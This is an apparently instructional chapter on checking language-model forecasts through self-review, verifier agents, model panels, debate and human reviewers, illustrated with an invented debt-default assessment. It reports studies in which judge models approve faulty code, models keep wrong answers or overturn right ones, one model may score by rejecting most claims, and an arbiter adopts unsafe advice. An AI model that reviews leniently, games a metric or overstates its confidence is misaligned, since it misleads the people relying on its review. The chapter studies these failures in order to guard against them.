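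| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews, no help | Reviews stopped at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions probably fell so sharply because the wrong options also looked relevant, and the request for a review made the model more likely to choose one of them. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

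They also found that some gains came from a poor first prompt. In one writing test, reviewing raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When the researchers put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before reviewing and 75.1 after. An analyst who wants a base rate and a list of past defaults should therefore ask for them at the start. The models they tested are long out of date, but the two flaws can still make a new review method look better than it is.

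### The model's error and the user's error

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models treat their own errors differently from other people's. It placed each error once in the user's message and once as the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. For example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply began with the same words, it ended the reply there without correcting the error.

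Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (success rate after its own error)/(success rate after the user's error).

If a model reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average for 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, because the errors were the same in both cases.

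The models failed mostly because they did not start checking. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. After an error of its own, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with its reasoning mode off, 79.3% with "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning on. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this to training data, since ordinary training examples rarely show someone making a mistake and correcting it, while text from reasoning models often does.

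These errors were planted in single replies, and nobody had asked the models to check anything. Asking for a review might have much the same effect as "Wait" did. Tsui also showed models' own errors back to them as the user's, and they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. So pasting a draft into a new conversation as someone else's work is worth trying, but the model would probably miss most of the errors.

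A model may also show self-preference, rating its own text above other text of equal quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) lists this among the known biases of models that grade text, citing 2024 work by Panickssery and colleagues. The bias matters most when a model chooses between its own assessment and a rival one. It is weaker evidence about reviews in which the model sees only its own draft.

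### Where self-review now works

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five more recent models review their answers without outside help. Averaged over the models, reviewing improved the results on every test. The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check, and reviewing removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without the model changing any right answer to a wrong one.

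On a broader reasoning test, the gains were larger for tasks with easily checked answers (a correlation of 0.65) and for tasks that needed more reasoning (0.54). Performance on tasks with neither quality, such as recommending films, improved little or got worse. Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing, but by analogy, a model reviewing a debt assessment should be fairly good at noticing that its probabilities don't add up, and worse at deciding how much weight to give a minister's threat, which is more like recommending a film.

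*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) provides more direct evidence. One agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, recommended whether to insure a business and on what terms. A second agent, running the same model as a sceptical critic, checked every fact stated in the draft against the application documents and the insurer's rules, and the first agent then revised its recommendation once. In one case, a restaurant's application said that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The critic found the contradiction after the first agent had missed it.

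Across 500 cases, the critic raised the share of correct decisions from 92% to 96% and cut the share of cases with invented details from 11.3% to 3.8%. It objected in 45% of cases, and about one in eight of its objections was a false alarm.

The cases came from a curated dataset, and Roy and Singh describe their results as upper bounds on what an insurer would see in practice. The critic could also compare the draft with documents and written rules. It could detect a contradiction between a menu and a form, but it could not have detected a bar that both had left out. The study did not test whether a second reading by the first agent, without the critic's role, would have done as well.

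### Keeping wrong answers and spoiling right ones

A review can fail by keeping a wrong answer or replacing a right one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both errors in 29 open models. The table gives examples from that study and from Stav and colleagues, with percentages calculated from the published counts and shares.

| Model | Task | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
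|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | School maths | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | School maths | 35% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Causal claims | 40% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Expert exam | 12% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expert exam | 16% | 27% |

OLMo is the clearest case of a model accepting its own work. It got 786 of 1,319 problems wrong, and its review corrected none of them. It explicitly kept 869 answers, and since only 533 of all 1,319 were right, at least 336 of those it kept were wrong.

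Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, dropped most of its right answers on the expert exam. Only 11% of its first answers were right, so many of those may have been lucky guesses it could not defend. In a word game, it changed its clue on about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

Whether reviewing pays also depends on how good the first answers were:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h,

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that the review corrects and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose r is 30% and h is 5%. A model that starts at 50% gains 12.5 points, but one that starts at 90% loses 1.5. Stronger models may also have errors that are harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do.

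Telling a model to be tougher on itself does not reliably correct its errors. Zhang compared five review prompts on 11 models, using yes-or-no questions about short texts, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it least. Prompts that pushed harder for a change turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

The causal questions came from Corr2Cause, the test of inferring causes from correlations. Reviewing their answers lowered accuracy for 9 of 26 models but raised it from 56% to 84% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Most of the claims in Corr2Cause are invalid, so a model can score well by rejecting nearly all of them. Qwen3-Coder may have improved by rejecting more claims on its second try rather than by reasoning better.

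Newer models still make both kinds of mistake. *SciΠvot* (2026) tested five models on decisions at turning points in research projects. The models could reread the project files when reviewing their decisions, but nobody told them whether they were right. The first review repaired 422 errors and introduced 302, raising average accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. A second review lowered it to 42.3%. In one case, Opus wrongly chose a larger neural network, switched to the reference plan on its first review, and switched back on its second. Its reason for switching back contradicted the project's code, which it could have read.

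OLMo therefore accepts answers without challenge on school maths, but Haiku in the word game and the insurance critic do not. More generally, models are poor at telling which of their answers need changing.

### Estimating their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) examined this weakness with programming tasks. In one experiment, they offered each model nine contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it learned whether its program had worked.

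All the models were overconfident and remained so after repeated failures, but some learned more than others. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved markedly. The models that improved did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts, and they became little better at picking out the ones they could complete.

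In these contracts the models received a verdict after every attempt, which a model reviewing a twelve-month forecast does not get. An experiment closer to that situation gave ten models long programming tasks and asked for a new estimate after each step, without telling them how the work was going. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and reasoning models did no better than the others. Some of the Sonnet models became much better at separating successes from failures when they reviewed their finished work, so a final review may still be useful to a reader.

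People also overestimate themselves, but they seem to adjust better afterwards. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon study that asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores on tasks such as trivia and identifying sketches, then estimate them again afterwards. People typically lowered their estimates after doing worse than expected, while the chatbots if anything raised theirs. On average, Gemini predicted it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and afterwards estimated it had identified 14.40. Gemini is the extreme case, and the chatbots studied are now old.

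### What a lenient judge praised

Wahi's report shows how a model can examine a fault and approve of it. Wahi spent months running systems in which one model rewrote another's instructions and a third, the judge, graded the results. In one test, the judge rated software from 1 to 5. It praised the conventional style of a program that would run out of memory under heavy use and gave it 4 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave 4 to a program that contained passwords in plain text and silently discarded every error message. It had commented on the error handling, calling it "defensive".

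The same thing could happen with a risk assessment. A reviewer might read "The IMF programme is driving the crisis", recognise it as a causal claim and praise the assessment for explaining causes.

Wahi rewrote the judge's instructions four times, with stricter definitions, limits on the score for known faults and a request for step-by-step checks. None of these changes improved the judge's agreement with the reference ratings. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 23 of the 54 programs (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%), but the original instructions had already produced 25 matches. A model had also supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings.

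Fixed rules in ordinary software were a stricter check than the reviewing model. The software rejected any change that broke the required format or added too many examples, even if the reviewing model had approved it, and reversed changes that lowered the measured results. It did so 13 times in about 50 rounds. Six of those cases were changes that the reviewing model had approved and that then made results worse. One of them cut the success rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

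A forecast can't be measured against the outcome until the outcome is known, so the last of these rules has no quick equivalent for a debt assessment. But software can check that the probabilities add up to 100%, that every figure has a source and a date, and that quoted words appear in the source.

Wahi also proposes dividing the judge's job among four roles: one lists the facts, two argue for and against, and one decides. Serious faults would automatically limit the score. Wahi has not tested this design and makes no claims about its performance. Two of the failed rewrites had already put such limits in the judge's instructions, so software might have to enforce them.

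### Signs of an empty review

Suppose the model reviews the invented assessment, reports that the analysis is "well supported", and returns this:

> There is approximately an 85% likelihood of a sovereign debt crisis. The country faces a potentially unprecedented and catastrophic unravelling, although the situation remains complex. The IMF programme is a key driver of the crisis.

The revision changes only the wording of the assessment. The probability is the same, "potentially" and "complex" are empty hedges, and "a key driver" still reverses cause and effect. The model has added no source or date, and its report doesn't list any claim that it tested. A reader can check this in a few minutes by comparing the two versions and marking every change to a number, a claim or a source.

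An unchanged assessment may be right. A useful review would then list the comparisons it made, such as the start date of the programme against the month when the government lost access to the bond market, and the results that would have changed the forecast. If a review lowers a forecast from 85% to 75% without identifying a mistake or new evidence, the reader has no more reason to believe the second figure than the first.

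A model's apology for an error doesn't show that it has corrected the error. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* found that a model's explanation of its own error can conflict with how accurate and confident it is in other sessions. A reader should look for the correction itself and check it against the source.

An analyst can also test the review directly by planting known errors in a copy of the draft. This adapts an idea from Wahi, who planted cases that no honest system could pass, so that a perfect score would reveal cheating. The analyst might change the fall in output in 1998 from 3% to 13%, move the IMF loan to a date before the loss of market access, and make the four probabilities add up to 110%, then ask for the usual review with the same sources available. If the model finds only the wrong total, its approval is some evidence that the draft's arithmetic is correct,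 but very little evidence that its history is.

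## Bringing in an independent reviewer

If a model has read a false claim that a country never defaulted, it won't find the country's defaults in 1998 and 2011 by rereading its own notes. A reviewer that starts again from the original question and searches for its own sources might find them within minutes. An analyst can get this kind of check in several ways, which differ in cost and in the errors they can catch.

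| Method | How it works | Cost | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent second pass | A separate run answers the question without seeing the draft | About the same as the first run | Missing facts, misread sources, unstable numbers | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Cross-model review | A different model checks the draft | One run on another model | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Mistakes both models make; missing facts, unless it also searches |
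| Averaging | Software averages several forecasts | One run per forecast | Random variation in the number | Shared bias; faults in wording or causes |
| Debate | Models criticise one another's answers | Several runs per round | Flaws that a critic can point to | Mistakes that most of the models share or that one defends confidently |
| Human review | A person checks the assessment | Hours of skilled work | Misunderstood questions, local circumstances | Fluent mistakes, especially if the person reads the draft first |

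These methods can be combined, for example by running the second pass on a different model. How much each one helps depends mostly on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft.

### When two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the errors in an assessment. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the errors. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

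p² + r × p × (1 − p),

where p is the share that each misses and r is the correlation. With r at 0.6, this comes to 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 21.6%. An independent second reviewer catches 70% of the errors that got past the first, while the correlated one catches only 28%.

A less thorough reviewer can therefore be the better choice. If it misses half of all errors, but independently of the first reviewer, 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of errors remain undetected, compared with 21.6%.

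Different language models can miss the same errors for several reasons. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, point out that different models may share training text, writing norms and the effects of similar preference training. Two copies of one model share all of these. Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they read the same false web page, and using a different model doesn't prevent that. In the LiveMacroEval test of economic estimates, agents running on models from three companies all erred in the same direction when a series suddenly reversed.

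Ba and colleagues examined panels of 5 to 17 models that chose between two answers by majority vote. Depending on the test, the majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, a panel of 17 was wrong on 23%. If the models' errors were independent and every item equally hard, the majority would be wrong that often only if each model were right about 59% of the time, barely better than guessing. It is more likely that the individual models were more accurate than that but tended to fail on the same items. The 37% figure is less certain because that test had only 419 items and five models.

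On one item from another test, all the models agreed on the wrong answer. A vote count could not have revealed the error, but the models' preferences were unusually sensitive to the order in which they saw the two answers. Ba and colleagues combine this sensitivity with two other warning signs, an evenly split panel and a model whose confidence doesn't fit the rest of the panel's views. The half of the MMLU verdicts that their method rated safest had an error rate of 6%. The rate was 8% when they used only how evenly the panel's probabilities were split, so the simple measure provided most of the benefit. An analyst can check for the same sensitivity to order by asking a reviewer to read the case against a default first, then repeating the review with the case for a default first.

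### One model, with and without a verifier

The closest test of an independent second pass in forecasting is an addition to LiveMacroEval. Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to forecast American economic figures released between 9 July and 7 August 2026. In one, a single agent answered a plain prompt. In the other, an orchestrating agent sent the task to a researcher and a verifier. The researcher collected a first estimate and sources for every figure, and the verifier rederived and cross-checked each number. The orchestrator then reconciled the two sets of estimates.

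As in the main test, a surprise is the gap between the official figure and the professional consensus, measured here relative to its usual size for that indicator. An agent's predicted surprise is the gap between its forecast and the consensus. The table also includes a single agent running on GPT-5.

| | Claude alone | Claude with researcher and verifier | GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of predicted surprise (actual: 0.62) | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
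| Surprises predicted in the correct direction | 38% | 54% | 54% |
| Score, judged by share prices | −0.080 | +0.020 | −0.118 |
| Score, judged by the figures themselves | −0.404 | +0.019 | −0.267 |

As before, a score of 0 matches the consensus and a positive score beats it. The last row uses the same formula but replaces the actual movement in share prices with the movement the official figures would normally cause, so other influences on the market affect it less. Only the team beat the consensus.

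To see why smaller predictions helped, suppose the actual surprise is +1. The consensus predicts no surprise, so its squared error is 1. An agent that predicts +0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, but one that predicts +2.5 has a squared error of 2.25, which is worse than the consensus even though the direction is right. A prediction in the wrong direction is always worse than the consensus, and its error grows with the size of the prediction.

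Zhao and colleagues derive an exact condition for beating the consensus. Let κ be the overall size of an agent's predictions relative to the actual values, and let φ measure how well the two line up, from −1 for exactly opposite to 1 for perfect alignment. The agent's squared error divided by that of the consensus is

1 + κ² − 2κφ,

which is below 1 only if κ is less than 2φ. When judged by share prices, the team had a κ of 0.10 and a φ of 0.25, so it met the condition easily. The best size is κ = φ, which means the team was more timid than it needed to be. Claude alone had a κ of 0.34 and a φ of −0.08. Because its φ was negative, shrinking its predictions could only have brought it closer to the consensus, never past it. The team needed better direction as well as more restraint.

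This doesn't prove that the verifier caused the improvement. The comparison covered about a month, and each design ran in only one configuration. The published percentages for direction would fit 5 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, which would be an improvement of only two predictions. The team's lead over Claude alone was statistically significant when judged by the figures themselves but not by share prices. GPT-5 got the direction right as often as the team without any verifier, but scored poorly because its predictions were too large.

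The team also averaged 173 web searches per completed run in Zhao and colleagues' logs from late August, after the scored period. The verifier made 49% of all the searches, so it was gathering evidence, not just approving the researcher's work. But more searching could have helped even without a separate verifier. Better data alone had mixed effects. A financial plug-in, used without the paid subscriptions that some of its tools need, roughly halved the single agent's errors on the figures that move share prices most, but increased them on the others.

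Zhao and colleagues suggest that the predictions shrank because the orchestrator had to reconcile two estimates. For example, if one estimate implies a surprise of +1.2 and the other −0.4, the midpoint is +0.4. If this is the main reason, averaging two ordinary runs might give much of the same benefit without the team's fifteen minutes per run. A better test would compare the team with the average of two single-agent runs that make the same number of searches, and repeat the comparison several times.

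### Averaging, voting and weighing the evidence

Averaging two forecasts gives a Brier score at least as good as the average of their separate scores, but the improvement can be tiny. Suppose one run gives an 85% chance of default, another gives 55%, and the country doesn't default. Their Brier scores are 0.7225 and 0.3025, an average of 0.5125. The averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.49. The improvement of 0.0225 is the square of half the gap between the forecasts, so there is no improvement when the two runs agree.

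More runs help less and less if they share errors. When forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging n of them reduces the variance of the error to

r + (1 − r)/n

of its original value. If r is 0.6, five forecasts reduce it to 68%, and no number of forecasts can bring it below 60%. The models' World Cup forecasts were so similar that averaging them had little room to help.

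When model forecasters read one another's reasons, their estimates can converge without new evidence, as in Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware panels. Averaging the estimates from before the discussion is safer because they keep more of the original differences.

Voting has similar limits. In *AgentCDM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (not the LiveMacroEval team) compared six voting methods and two kinds of deciding agent on exam questions. One agent simply read the other agents' answers and analyses. The other followed a version of the analysis of competing hypotheses. It listed the possible answers, marked each piece of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant for each answer, and preferred the answer with the least evidence against it. It then tried to refute its choice.

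| Correct on MMLU | One agent | Best vote | Deciding agent, no method | Deciding agent, competing hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 67.0% | 68.0% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 65.2% | 68.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.4% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 68.7% | 68.6% | 72.1% | 76.2% |

Voting gained at most 1.6 points over a single agent. Using a deciding agent without a method was risky, and it made Mistral 8.5 points worse. Weighing the hypotheses gave the best result for all four models, although for Mistral it nearly tied with voting. These models are old, and an exam question lists every possible answer. But an analyst asking why a country is in trouble has to think of the hypotheses first, because the method can't select an explanation that nobody listed.

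### How debate can strengthen a mistake

Debate prompts a model to look for flaws, and in the CLadder test it corrected many wrong answers about causes, but it also gives each side a position to defend. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested ten models in 60 three-round policy debates. After each speech, the model that wrote it privately estimated its chance of winning. Since only one side can win, the average should be 50%. It was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with at least 75% confidence.

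The researchers then had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. Average confidence started at 50.0% but rose to 57.1%, with most of the increase coming after the first exchange. None of these debates ended with both sides more than 75% confident of winning. Telling the models their odds therefore greatly reduced overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

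These numbers measure confidence in winning an argument rather than confidence in a forecast. The models had to defend assigned positions, and all of them date from early 2025 or before. Still, if an agent has to argue throughout a debate that a default will happen, a separate model that hasn't taken a side should state the probability afterwards.

Even a separate judge can be swayed by who says something and how. *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 questions with evidence for both safe and unsafe advice. Agents debated each question, and an arbiter then read the debate and the evidence. The researchers kept the evidence the same but changed how many agents favoured the unsafe advice, whether one of them had a senior job title, or how confident they sounded. The table shows how often the arbiter adopted the unsafe advice when the agents and the arbiter all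 ran on the model deepseek-chat.

| Support for the unsafe advice | Three agents | Five agents | Five agents, evidence judged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced debate between equals | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A majority of the agents | 68% | 100% | 2% |
| An agent with a senior title | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Agents with a confident tone | 33% | 100% | 0% |

In one medical triage case, an agent introduced as the "clinical policy lead" argued for delaying care, and the arbiter deferred to it. Larger teams did worse here, and longer debates made the arbiter more likely to ignore safety warnings when the majority was wrong.

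The last column shows a correction that Mao and colleagues designed. The arbiter first decides from the evidence alone. Software then removes names, titles and expressions of certainty from the debate before the arbiter reads it, and the arbiter may change its decision only if it finds evidence there that it had overlooked. Judging the evidence first seems to matter most, because in a separate comparison, leaving out that step raised the arbiter's worst rate of unsafe decisions from 5% to 16%, while leaving in the names and titles made no clear difference. Simply telling the arbiter to resist social pressure mostly produced answers that the software couldn't read.

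The experiment could show that debate does harm but not that it helps, because a single model reading the same evidence never adopted the unsafe advice, which left debate nothing to correct. The researchers also told some agents to push the unsafe advice, which ordinary reviewers wouldn't do. But a draft that opens with "an unprecedented and catastrophic unravelling" has the same confident tone as those agents, so a reviewer should examine the evidence before reading the draft.

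A reviewer's confidence is not a dependable sign of a good review. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had one agent argue for an essay's score and another audit the argument, and measured each agent's confidence from its token probabilities. When they compared a seriously flawed argument with one without such flaws, the flawed one had lower confidence about 80% of the time. For the auditor's responses, the figure was only 63%, where chance would give 50%. This result is for essay scoring, but it suggests checking an auditor's evidence even when the auditor seems confident.

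### People as reviewers

A person can ring the finance ministry, remember the last restructuring or notice that a question makes no sense, but these advantages shrink if they simply adopt the model's answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. According to the Romanian news site HotNews.ro, more than 3,000 people took part in five experiments. The questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and the researchers deliberately chose a chatbot that got almost all of them wrong.

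People answered "I don't know" 44% of the time without the chatbot and 3% of the time with it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. If accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. The effect was similar whether people asked for the advice or the screen displayed it automatically.

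Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones made them consult and follow the chatbot less. They became more accurate and said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without the chatbot. An organisation that rewards reviewers for finding errors rather than for finishing quickly may therefore reduce the problem but probably won't eliminate it.

The researchers chose questions that the chatbot would get wrong, so the experiments don't show that AI advice usually makes people less accurate. Film trivia also differs from a professional's own subject. But a reviewer's job is to catch the model's mistakes, and the participants rarely rejected one. It is sensible to ask reviewers to write down their own probability and reasons before they see the draft, although the experiments did not test this. Reviewers should be allowed to answer "I don't know".

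### What happened to the devil's advocate

Intelligence agencies have long worried about reviewers who share the prevailing view. On 4 October 1973, American agencies judged a major war between Israel and its Arab neighbours unlikely in the immediate future. Egypt and Syria attacked two days later. William Colby, the CIA's new director, acknowledged that the problem was more how analysts had interpreted the facts than a lack of them. He wanted the consensus to be challenged automatically, and his staff looked into having a permanent devil's advocate to argue against it.

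The staff interviewed current and former managers and reported in November 1974. Most of the managers opposed the idea. They argued that everyone would know the advocate was playing a role, which would push the advocate towards extreme positions and make the objections easy to dismiss. One asked what policy-makers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to believe. Many thought that colleagues should challenge a paper while it was still in draft. The staff noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions of the idea least likely to have any real effect.

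The proposal did not lead to a permanent office or procedure at the time, but it helped prepare the way for later efforts, including a CIA "Red Cell" set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The managers' objections are opinions, and nobody measured whether a devil's advocate would have improved the forecasts. The managers did see more value in a challenge when being wrong would have very serious consequences. A debt default that could close a country's banks would be such a case.

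Like a person playing a role, a model told to attack an assessment will probably produce objections whether or not the assessment is sound. An analyst can deal with this by accepting only objections that come with a source, a date or a calculation. A separate search may also lead a reviewer to real disagreement without being told to object.

Critics also need some power to stop a bad draft. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-analysis system at Isotopes AI in which critics can veto work that fails criteria set in advance, and a majority of other agents cannot overrule them. The company reports that the system intercepted more than 90% of errors before users saw them, with an overhead of 38.6% across 522 sessions. These are its own figures, and the interception rate can include only errors that somebody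 eventually found. Setting criteria in advance is still useful because it stops a reviewer from lowering the standard after reading a persuasive draft.

### A review of the invented assessment

For the debt question, the analyst could give a different model the exact question, its settlement rules and the date, but not the draft. The reviewer would search for its own evidence, preferably from original sources such as central-bank releases and past bond announcements, since news sites often copy one another. It would answer a fixed question for each of the four errors, then compare its answers with the draft.

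| Possible error | Question for the reviewer | Example of a reason to reject the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | How often do comparable governments default within a year, and what evidence justifies a different probability here? | The draft gives 85% but cites evidence that supports far less |
| Inflated wording | What has happened before, and how severe was it? | The draft says "unprecedented", but the reviewer has found two earlier defaults |
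| Reversed cause | When did each event begin, and what else could explain the connection? | The country lost access to the bond market before the IMF programme began |
| Misread indicator | When did each warning sign turn, and when did the figures come out? | Unemployment spells lengthened after output had begun to fall |

When the two models disagree, the analyst should first look for a fact that explains the gap. Suppose the corrected draft gives a 43% chance of default and the reviewer gives 25%. The reviewer has found that another government has agreed to postpone repayment of a large loan. The analyst gives the first model this fact but not the 25%, so that it can respond to the evidence without copying the number. The first model then lowers its forecast to 33%.

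The remaining gap comes from different views of whether parliament will approve the budget cuts that the IMF requires. No source can settle that yet, so averaging is reasonable, but the average alone would hide the disagreement. A person who has already written down an estimate can then check the whole record, which might read:

> The estimated probability of default by 31 October 2027 is 29%, the average of two forecasts, 33% and 25%. The forecasts differ because the reviewer thinks parliament is more likely to approve the budget cuts. Both forecasts are due for review after the vote in March.

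The analyst can also measure how independent the two models are by extending the planted-error test. Suppose the analyst plants 50 errors in old assessments. Each model misses 15 (30%), and both miss the same 11 (22%). With these shares, the earlier formula gives a correlation of (0.22 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.62. That would be a good reason to try a different reviewer, even one that misses more errors on its own. Fifty errors give only a rough estimate. The planted errors need to include false or missing facts as well as arithmetic slips, because two models may be independent on one kind and not on the other.
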